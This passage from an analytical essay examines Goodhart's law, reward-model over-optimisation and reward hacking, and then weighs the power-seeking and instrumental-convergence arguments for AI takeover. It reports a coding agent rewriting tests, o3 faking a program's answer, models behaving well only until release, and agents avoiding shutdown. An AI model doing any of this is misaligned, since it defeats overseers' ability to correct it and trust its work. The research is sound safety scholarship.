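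A reader can estimate *s* roughly by testing the defender with decoys. She collects twenty failures with known and unrelated causes, such as a worn gear, a search tool that timed out and a mislabelled file, and describes only what each system did. She mixes these with twenty failures of the kind the framework should explain, and asks the defender, who shouldn't have seen any of them before, which ones the framework covers and what the proxy was in each. If he finds a proxy in nineteen of the decoys, his success with the other twenty is almost no evidence for the framework. If he finds one in only two decoys but in eighteen of the others, the framework at least picks out failures that differ from the decoys in some way.

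## Specification gaming as Goodhart effects

It is easy to describe almost any case of specification gaming as an instance of Goodhart's law, so being able to do so is weak evidence that the law explains the case. Some researchers have tried to make the law more precise by distinguishing the mechanisms behind it, and others by proving theorems about when a proxy fails.

### Four mechanisms

In the discussion that Manheim and Garrabrant later expanded into their paper, Garrabrant denied that Goodhart's law is a single phenomenon. He counted "(at least) four different mechanisms", which call for different remedies.

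A *regressional* effect comes from selecting on noise. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best on a short test. The winner is probably both good and lucky, so its score is higher than its quality warrants. Every inexact measure has this problem. The developer should still keep the winner, since she has no better evidence, and she can run a second test with independent errors to find out how good it is.

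An *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people saw the proxy work. The designers may have learned too simple a version of the relationship between the proxy and the goal, like someone who fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight where the data are. Or the relationship may change, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can measure. A *reward model*, for example, is a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. If people preferred the longer of two ordinary answers, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers become absurdly long. The usual remedy is to limit how far the system moves from familiar outputs, for instance by choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth of answers instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

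In a *causal* effect, someone changes the measure, or something that affects it, in a way that breaks the measure's connection with the goal. A teacher who alters students' recorded grades doesn't improve their learning, and a coding agent that rewrites failing tests to make them pass doesn't improve its program. The obvious remedy is to stop the agent from editing the tests, but milder cases are harder to prevent. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two tests may both rise while each becomes a worse predictor of the other.

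An *adversarial* effect needs a second party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Researchers worry about an AI model that has different goals from its developers, can predict that they will release whichever model behaves best in testing, and behaves well until then. Keeping the test secret works only if the model can't guess what is in it, and nobody knows of a good general remedy.

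In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critic argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. Taller people are better at basketball on average. Choosing the tallest candidate won't find the best player, but height needn't be a worse guide among tall people than among everyone else, so the measure hasn't *ceased* to be good. The critic also finds the adversarial variant too broad. It does differ in kind from the other three variants, because an adversary can work through any of their mechanisms. One of the taxonomy's authors replied that the paper had already called the adversarial cases less clear than the rest.

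One can also match the variants to the stage at which a specification went wrong. Designers have an ideal in mind and write down an objective, and the trained system then behaves as if it had an objective, which may differ from the written one. If the written objective falls short of the ideal, the effect is regressional or extremal. For example, a reward that doesn't penalize breaking a vase works until the robot's fastest route runs through the vase. If the system tampers with the reward signal, the effect is causal. Adversarial effects don't belong to any one stage. This mapping can help designers decide whether to rewrite the objective or protect the signal. But one of the researchers who proposed it later took the lack of discussion as a sign that connecting such classifications is less valuable than they had thought.

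Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, reclassifies the variants by what somebody got wrong about a causal diagram: which things affect which, how they do so, or how large a part chance plays. On this account, all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causes. But Manheim and Garrabrant had said that their causal variant doesn't require misunderstanding, since the intervention itself can break the relationship. Mateusz's claim is also hard to test, because most plans that fail, including those that don't involve proxies, do so because somebody was wrong about their effects.

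### Harder selection can help or harm

Suppose a developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each output has a goal value *G* and an error *X*, which are independent and normally distributed with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is

*M* = *G* + *X*.

The highest of ten standard normal values is 1.54 on average. The proxy's standard deviation is √2 times the goal's, so the output with the highest proxy score out of ten scores about 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18 on average. On average, half of that score comes from the goal and half from the error, so the expected goal value is 1.09.

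The right-hand column below changes only the error, which now follows a Cauchy distribution. It is also bell-shaped, but extreme values are far more common.

| Outputs to choose from | Expected goal value, normal error | Expected goal value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

Harder selection keeps helping when errors are normally distributed. It helps only at first when they follow a Cauchy distribution, and a developer who chooses from 1,000 outputs does hardly better than one who picks at random.

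Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value returns to its ordinary average as the required score rises. A very high score then most likely comes from one enormous error, which is no reason to expect a good output. When the independent error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit. For example, extreme values of a normally distributed error are so rare that a very high score usually combines a fairly good output with a fairly large error.

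So "reduce the optimisation" is good advice in one column and bad advice in the other, and a developer can't tell which case applies from the gap between score and goal. With normal errors, the gap grows from 1.09 for the best of 10 to 1.77 for the best of 100. A developer who therefore went back to 10 would shrink the gap but get worse outputs. A defender of Goodhart's law who predicts only that less optimisation will shrink the gap may be right in every task and still recommend the wrong remedy. To choose the remedy, a developer needs a prediction of how less optimisation will affect performance on the goal.

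*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a *benign* form, in which the proxy stops being informative but the goal keeps improving. The normal case is an example of the benign form. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71 across all outputs, but only about 0.13 among those that score above 10. This is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because selection has nearly destroyed the statistical relationship. Yet the selected outputs have an expected goal value of about 5, so the developer still benefits from the selection.

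### When the error depends on the goal

The table assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post that explains the same results in plainer language, calls this unrealistic because ambitious plans, for instance, would probably have larger effects and also be harder to evaluate. A commenter argues that an expert can usually tell whether a research proposal is good, but that superhumanly clever manipulation in the proposal would completely break the link between the expert's judgment and the proposal's quality. Such an error, the commenter adds, wouldn't behave like random noise.

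Kwa and colleagues show that light-tailed errors alone don't protect a developer from Goodhart effects. In their example the goal is normally distributed, as before. Outputs with a goal value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other outputs have no error. The proxy is therefore right on average at every goal value. But an output with a true value of 6 is about a one-in-a-billion event, while a mediocre output with an error of 5 or 6 is fairly common, so a high enough score almost always comes from a mediocre output. Under extreme selection the expected goal value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues write, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre outputs. Their main point still holds, because the goal value would have increased without limit if the errors had been the same size but independent of the goal.

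Majka and El-Mhamdi give a worse case, in which the goal value can't be negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal value is smallest. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², outputs that score above 100 have an expected goal value of about 1/10,000. If the chance is 1/*x*³, so that very large errors are rarer, the expected goal value is about 1/1,000,000. Lighter error tails therefore do more damage in this case, whereas heavier tails do more damage when errors are independent of a light-tailed goal. Predicting the result of harder selection requires knowing both how common large errors are and which outputs have them.

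### Over-optimisation in reward models

Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They usually measure the drift by *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is meant to keep the model's outputs within the range that the reward model scores reliably.

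Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a faulty reward model gives some useless answer a million points, and the original model writes this answer once in a million tries. Training that raises the rate to once in a thousand adds almost 1,000 points to the average reward without improving the answers. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the model behaves as before the rest of the time. Kwa and colleagues note that this shows such a model exists, but not that training would find it.

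They also looked at the tails of two open-source reward models. They had a language model write 16,000 short texts, and the rewards that the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave them looked roughly normal. A plot of Starling's scores on random text was harder to interpret. They then searched for texts that Starling would overrate, and found only small gains in reward on texts that the language model would almost never write. Most of this suggests light tails, though they didn't measure the errors directly and couldn't search every possible text.

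The theorem about independent errors therefore implies that harder optimisation should keep helping. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2022 that if a model is optimised too far against a small reward model, its real performance starts to fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent, perhaps because optimising for high errors also activates features people dislike. They allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may instead have had heavier tails than the open-source ones. The theory was useful here because the conflicting result showed that at least one of its premises was false. But nobody had measured the dependence between the errors, so for now that explanation is a guess made to fit the result.

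Wang and colleagues survey later findings. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar declines with methods that don't train a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data was complete. Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. In another study, reward models that reasoned before scoring answers did better on validation tests than those that scored them directly, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used the scores to train other models.

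The survey presents the decline as a "structural guarantee" whenever a model optimises a compressed objective. It cites Khalaf and colleagues, who find that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. This can't hold for every proxy, because when the proxy's errors are independent and normal, using it to pick the best of 100 outputs beats picking the best of 10, and picking the best of 1,000 beats both. The experiments support the narrower claim that the reward models researchers have tried usually have the kind of errors that cause a decline.

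### Features that nobody measures

Another line of theory assumes limited resources instead of random errors. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the true one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had tried in 2020 to show what will happen, rather than only what can. Neth restates and criticises their model in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

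In the model, people care about several features of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. Increasing any feature takes limited resources. As the system approaches the highest possible proxy value, it drives every unmeasured feature down to its minimum. If an unmeasured feature were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy couldn't yet have been at its highest value.

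Neth illustrates this with happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. People value *x* + *y*, neither can go below zero, and resources restrict them to

2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20.

The highest total people can reach is about 6.64, with 3.32 of happiness and 3.32 of beauty. A system that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If people started with 3 of each, their total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they started with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, so they benefit even though the proxy leaves out half of what they value.

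Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a technical condition under which optimising the proxy is supposed to make outcomes arbitrarily bad. Neth objects that their theorem shows this only if the minimum of some unmeasured feature is low enough, which it may not be. In the second case just described, people are protected because beauty can fall only so far. The condition also excludes any set of values on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for people with such values. Neth proposes replacing it with *Actual Balance*, which holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every possible situation in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, the system eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

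Actual Balance assumes that losing the feature would be bad, but the claim that the system will eliminate it comes from the model, so the argument isn't circular. People can also check the condition in advance. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for the number of tests its programs pass and doesn't measure how readable they are. The company can ask its engineers whether unreadable programs that pass every test would be worse than the programs it has now. It should also check that readability and passing tests compete for the agent's effort. If readable programs are easier for the agent to get right, making them less readable doesn't free any resources, and the model gives no reason to expect a decline.

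The results describe only the long run, not how quickly things get worse. Neth considers stopping the optimisation when the true goal starts to decline, and notes that Karwowski and colleagues suggest similar early stopping for reinforcement learning. This requires knowing whether the goal is improving or declining, which is difficult if people used a proxy because they couldn't measure the goal. The effects may also be delayed, or something other than the optimisation may have caused the decline.

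Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from a 2024 article by John and colleagues, who apply the idea far beyond AI. Its title mentions dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics and peacock tails, and describes proxy failure as an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. "Risk" is a sensible word, since some proxies in the models above do no harm. The range of examples is not strong evidence of a shared cause. A peacock's tail and a coding agent's altered tests may both involve a signal that no longer indicates what it used to, but evolution produced the tail and training produced the altered tests, so changing the training would affect only the agent.

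### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

In their survey, Wang and colleagues also propose a general theory of reward hacking, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. They assume that what people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truth, tone and safety, and that an evaluator compresses these into a simple score. Different behaviours can then receive the same score. For example, an evaluator might score a fabricated proof that looks valid as highly as a valid one. Training pushes the model towards high scores, so it learns to fabricate proofs if that is easier. Over repeated rounds, the model and the evaluator also adapt to each other, which can preserve the evaluator's blind spots.

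The hypothesis explains the Lego arm better than a theory on which failures must outscore successes, because it requires only that failing be an easier way to earn about the same score. It also predicts, testably, that fabricated proofs should become less common if a developer makes them harder to produce than valid ones without changing the scores.

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels. A model may exploit surface features such as length, take shortcuts concealed by plausible reasoning, manipulate the evaluator, or tamper with its environment, such as by rewriting tests. They expect models to move up these levels as they become more capable. This is a real prediction, but it needs a definition of "more capable" that doesn't include being better at tampering.

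Wang and colleagues take their evidence from experiments that other people ran for other reasons. Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew longer during training and that length accounted for much of the apparent improvement. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models for step-by-step reasoning gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. Pandey and colleagues tested twelve models, and the larger ones flattered users more, which the survey attributes to their being better at working out what a user believes. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't test a prediction, because Wang and colleagues already knew them when they formulated the hypothesis.

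Wang and colleagues' general argument that compression leads to reward hacking also has a gap, because it doesn't show that compression must lose information that affects the ranking of outputs. Wahi pointed out that a simplified score can still rank outputs correctly. Reward hacking may still be very common, since nobody knows how to build an evaluator that always ranks answers correctly on open-ended tasks.

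### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift their effort towards whatever the employer can measure. Wang and Huang treat an AI agent as the employee. Its work has *N* qualities, the evaluation covers only *K* of them, and the agent has limited effort to divide among them. Let *w* be how much a quality matters to the developer and *r* how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real priorities, drives the agent's behaviour. Each quality then has a *distortion index*:

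*D* = λ(*r*/*w*) + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers it,

*D* = 1 − λ if it doesn't.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that an assistant's accuracy, pleasantness and candour matter equally, with *w* = 1 for each. The evaluation's reward weights, *r*, are 2 for pleasantness, 0.5 for accuracy and 0 for candour. The indices are then 1.5 for pleasantness, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for candour. If effort is equally productive in all three, the agent should put the most effort into pleasing the user and the least into candour. A developer who can estimate *w*, *r* and λ can therefore make a much more specific prediction before release than that some proxy will fail.

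Some of the theory's other claims are less secure, including the claim that the agent puts too little effort into any measured quality whose index is below 1. Suppose there are two qualities with *w* = 1, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation rewards the first at 0.5 and ignores the second. The indices are 0.75 and 0.5. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the developer would want an even split, but the agent spends 69 percent of its effort on the first quality. That is too much, even though the index is below 1. When total effort is fixed, the split depends on how the indices compare with one another. A developer can correct the claim by using only these comparisons.

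Wang and Huang's more important claim is that distortion is inevitable whenever *K* is smaller than *N*. They say they place no restriction on how the evaluation turns qualities into a signal, and they count a single overall score as *K* = 1. But an overall score equal to the developer's true valuation would also be a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. The proof works mainly because the formula gives unmeasured qualities no reward, which is a separate assumption, though it may often be realistic.

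Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents receive more tools. Each tool adds one quality to check, whether the agent uses it correctly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A company that can run three checks per tool would cover 55 percent of the qualities with 10 tools and 6 percent with 100.

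The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion about hacking doesn't follow from it. Suppose all qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them with *r* = 1, λ is 0.5, and quality is again the square root of effort. The agent's total is then about 5 percent below the best possible with 2 qualities, 3.5 percent below with 10, and only 0.5 percent below with 100. In these cases the loss shrinks as coverage falls, because the one rewarded quality takes a smaller share of the agent's effort. The loss could grow if the reward for the measured quality increased with the number of qualities, but Wang and Huang would have to add this assumption.

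Their prediction may still be true. To test it, they suggest giving the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring whether its work gets worse on qualities that the evaluation ignores. They leave this experiment, and tests of the distortion index, to future work. They also conjecture that an agent above some level of capability will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate.

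### Checking the loose and the strict versions

The loose version of Goodhart's law says that a proxy and its goal diverge under enough optimisation. This excludes little, because "enough" can always mean more than there has been so far, and "diverge" can mean a growing gap, a fading correlation or a decline in the goal. The models above exclude much more. If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set shouldn't give worse answers. If it does, one of these assumptions is wrong. A system that keeps pursuing its proxy to the limit but leaves an unmeasured, competing feature well above its minimum would contradict Neth's version of the resource model.

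The direction of explanation is right in both versions when the proxy really was part of training. But people using the loose version often infer the proxy from the failure, and users of a strict version can make the same mistake with a more technical quantity. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependent errors explain over-optimisation. This is a possible cause, but their main evidence for it is the decline in performance. A researcher could test the suggestion separately by having people judge the quality of a fixed set of answers, then checking whether the answers that a reward model overrates most are unusually bad.

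Neither version gives all the cases one cause. Restricting the number of candidates helps when errors are heavy-tailed but does harm when they are normal and independent. Blocking access to the tests stops an agent from editing them but does nothing about a reward model that gives long answers higher scores. All these cases do share a more abstract cause, selection on a measure that differed from the goal, but the benign cases share it too. To separate harmful cases from benign ones, the strict accounts add conditions about tails, dependence or competition for resources. People can have evidence for one of these conditions without evidence for the others, so the strict version counts as several laws by Friedman's method.

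The recorded cases of specification gaming give the loose version very little support. They can give a strict account more, but mostly when the failures share an evaluator. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish real reasoning from a good imitation. A developer who finds fabricated proofs among the answers it rated highly has reason to expect fabricated legal arguments there too, and finding them would support the diagnosis. The boat's scoring system and the loose format check in the office tasks have no such connection, so someone who learns that the boat went in circles learns nothing about the summaries.

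## Takeover risk as instrumental convergence

Researchers have recorded many cases of specification gaming but no AI takeover. People who expect a takeover have to derive that prediction from assumptions about what advanced systems will be like, often using instrumental convergence. The quality of the derivation therefore matters more here than the number of cases it covers.

### From basic drives to power

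The thesis goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both papers argue that, even without knowing a highly capable AI's final goal, we can predict that it will tend to protect itself, keep its goals as they are, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom counts better thinking and better technology separately. An AI has much the same reason to keep its goal as to avoid shutdown. A machine that wants to make many paperclips will probably make fewer if it comes to want fewer, so it has a reason to prevent that change.

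Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a system's intelligence gives us no reason to expect it to care about people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that even a system whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove potential threats. People could be both a resource and a threat. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged most of these claims and never spelled out the whole argument.

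Power plays little explicit role in either of the early papers. Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many later researchers took up the concept, and that most of the behaviours on the original list can be described as pursuing power. Survival, money and better information all give an agent more power. Grouping the behaviours this way made the thesis more unified, but also made it depend on what "power" means.

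### Useful things that nobody pursues

In his definition, Bostrom claims that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow separates the two claims. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

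A defender could reply that such efforts will cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of making that assumption without evidence.

The first claim can also become trivial. If "power" means the ability to get what one wants without drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, but so is anything else that helps and has no drawbacks. This is close to the problem with saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If "power" instead means having more options, the claim isn't trivial, but it is sometimes false, because more options take longer to consider.

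In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds a third claim, that a takeover requires agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people pursue some power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Showing that agents will pursue some power therefore doesn't show that they will attempt a takeover.

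### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is common. The best-known result, which Thorstad restates, comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The paper models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state is, roughly, how much reward an agent could collect from there by acting as well as possible, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

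Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently, and the other lets it choose one of three end states to stay in. Only the reward of the final state counts. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw the rewards of the four possible final states, including shutdown, independently from the same continuous distribution, which lets us ignore ties. The best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so the best policy avoids shutdown with probability 3/4.

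Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and count the ways of reassigning them to states, so they don't need random draws. If shutdown is one of four states, four different rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, and 18 of these give the highest reward to a state other than shutdown. Their theorem covers much larger problems, but its guarantee is weaker than 3/4. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach either set by a third action, then at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. Avoiding shutdown therefore tends to be optimal in the many models that represent it as a single state the agent can never leave.

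Two later papers relax the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to agents that don't choose perfectly. The result applies to decision procedures that are *retargetable*, meaning that changing their goal or other parameters can redirect them to different outcomes. In the small example, an agent that makes equally noisy estimates of the four rewards and picks the outcome with the highest estimate still avoids shutdown three times in four. An agent that always takes the first action on a list isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

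In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar try to account for training. They assume that an agent has learned some goal consistent with the rewards it received and must then choose whether to accept shutdown in a new situation. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

### What training does to the figure

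The figure of 3/4 depends on treating shutdown as just another state. Developers may not train their systems that way. Let the four rewards be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose training adds a bonus *b* to the reward for shutdown. For *b* between 0 and 1, the probability that the best policy avoids shutdown becomes

3/4 − *b* + *b*⁴/4.

Training can also discourage shutdown, for instance by rewarding only work that a system must stay on to do. The same model represents this as a lower reward for shutdown.

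| Change to the shutdown reward | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 98% |
| −0.25 | 92% |
| 0 | 75% |
| +0.25 | 50% |
| +0.5 | 27% |

Adding more end states has a limited effect when shutdown carries a bonus. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, an agent avoids shutdown 99 percent of the time without a bonus, but only 49 percent of the time with a bonus of 0.5. No number of alternatives can raise the second figure above 50 percent, because half the time the bonus makes shutdown worth more than any other state could be.

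The theorem explains why an agent would avoid shutdown even without fear or a special wish to live, because its favourite outcome is probably one it can reach only by staying on. But to explain what a trained system does, we also need to know what training did to its goals, and the theorem doesn't cover that. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption only partly fills this gap. The 3/4 figure still holds if training left the values of all four end states completely open, but not if it taught the system something about shutdown that carries over to new situations.

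### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes a similar point against Turner and colleagues. They show that most reassignments of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad himself would help an old lady cross the street rather than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of the many crimes he could commit against her, but this hardly makes him more likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't choose his values by shuffling them. Thorstad thinks that if a superintelligence with reasonably good training preferred shutdown to harming people, that wouldn't be just luck either.

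He also asks what happens if designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state it does something pointless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the small example, and the agent picks one and stays there, there are twelve possible end states, and the chance that the best one lies outside Dreamland falls from 3/4 to 1/4. By the theorem's logic, developers could make an AI safer by telling it about more pointless things it could do.

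A defender will say that this wouldn't mislead a sophisticated agent, because it would value all nine kinds of sheep-counting about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it undermines the original count too. If the agent barely distinguishes the three end states in which it avoids shutdown, they are effectively one state, and the chance of avoiding shutdown is 1/2. Counting states is informative only when the agent could care about the differences between them. In the real world, there are probably many more such differences if the agent stays on than if it is shut down, which helps the defender, but this is a claim about the agent's goals and needs its own support.

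Thorstad's most damaging objection seems to be that the theorem is about resisting shutdown, and a system can resist being switched off without having taken over anything. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad finds no extended argument for this. An older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) comes closer to providing one. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them. The agent will drain a region it is indifferent to if it can gain something elsewhere by doing so. This would be disastrous for people living there, but the agent's indifference is an assumption of the model.

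Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects more broadly that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, although designers will try to choose good goals. He also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which leave out most of what we would expect from such a mind, including any understanding that taking over is wrong. A defender can reply that understanding morality doesn't guarantee acting on it. Thorstad accepts this, but thinks the defender has to argue that the failure to act on it would be bad enough to lead to takeover.

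The later paper considers one such argument, that we will fail to give AI the goals we want. Thorstad points out that a system which cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea also has the wrong goals, but to threaten humanity it would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care about something else so much more. He thinks the usual examples don't show that such extreme errors are likely. One agent learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests, but it was a very simple system. When he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

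That is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weak evidence about what it would do. OpenAI's o3 produced a plan to fake a program's answer, even though it could also tell METR that the plan went against the user's intention. Faking an answer is much less extreme than taking over the world, so this doesn't refute Thorstad, but it does mean that asking models what they would do can't settle the question.

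### Random goals and plans with several steps

Gallow grants much of what Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks which choices become more likely if she acts rationally.

His answer is that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, however the decision is set up. This is consistent with the figure of 3/4. The small example has four complete plans: shut down, or stay on and go to the first, second or third end state. Shutdown has an even chance of being better than any given one of the other plans, but only a one-in-four chance of being better than all three. The agent avoids shutdown if any of the three is better, so it does so with probability 3/4.

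A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected along these lines. The commenter imagined an agent that can make small changes to the world over a million steps, and can use its first step to develop technology that makes every later change ten times as large. Either of any two complete plans might be equally likely to be the better one, but almost all the best plans could still begin by developing the technology, and convergence concerns that first step.

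Gallow does find a bias of this kind, towards choices that allow for more choices later, and another towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, Sia's likes and dislikes tend to average out, so the act is less likely to be her favourite (or her least favourite). He replied to the commenter that these two biases can conflict. Plans that start with technology are more numerous but less predictable, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then proposed removing the uncertainty and keeping the number of actions the same, so that only the advantage of larger changes would remain.

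Either bias can be the stronger one in the small example. Suppose the values of all outcomes are independent and normally distributed, and the result of shutdown is certain. If each of the three other plans leads to one of four outcomes at random, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown falls from 75 to 65 percent. With 100 outcomes per plan, it falls to 53 percent. It can't fall below half here, because shutdown is only a single plan. But if the agent can shut down in two ways whose certain results it values independently, the chance of staying on falls to about 29 percent with 100 outcomes for each other plan.

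Gallow also warns that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and get the same choice again if she lives. He finds that, other things being equal, she may well play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing. Removing humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since dealing with other agents forces many decisions. He thinks the biases are real but support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

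### Which kinds of power agents prefer

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis, and tries to define power independently of an agent's goal. He treats an agent's situation as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. His random agent maximises expected utility, and we have no reason to think it prefers any particular outcome to another.

If one situation offers every lottery that a second offers and some others, the random agent is more likely to choose the first, though not certain to, because it may not care about the additional lotteries. If the first situation extends the second in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney also compares situations after swapping outcomes, so they needn't offer the same things. If one situation's set of lotteries is larger in this sense,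 the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

These comparisons cover several items on the original list. A living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. An agent with free information can always ignore it. Extra money may improve an agent's prospects whatever its goals are, though Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

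However, one option rarely offers everything the other does and more in real choices. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations could predict the random agent's choices without more knowledge of its goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent eliminate one outcome, and the result is then drawn at random from the other nine. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that likes everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. The two agents would choose differently, so neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts both choices.

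The exception is an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive use in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope to control everything. He also notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

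Tarsney's and Gallow's results appear to conflict over self-improvement. Tarsney counts the ability to learn more from evidence as a gain in power, while Gallow thinks that an agent who becomes cleverer may leave more to chance, since it can't predict what it will then decide. Much of the difference arises because Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, while Gallow's may also care about how it reaches them and might prefer not to know the future.

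### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that goal preservation doesn't belong on the list of instrumentally convergent behaviours. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down some cake on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to take a necessary means to a goal she had at the time.

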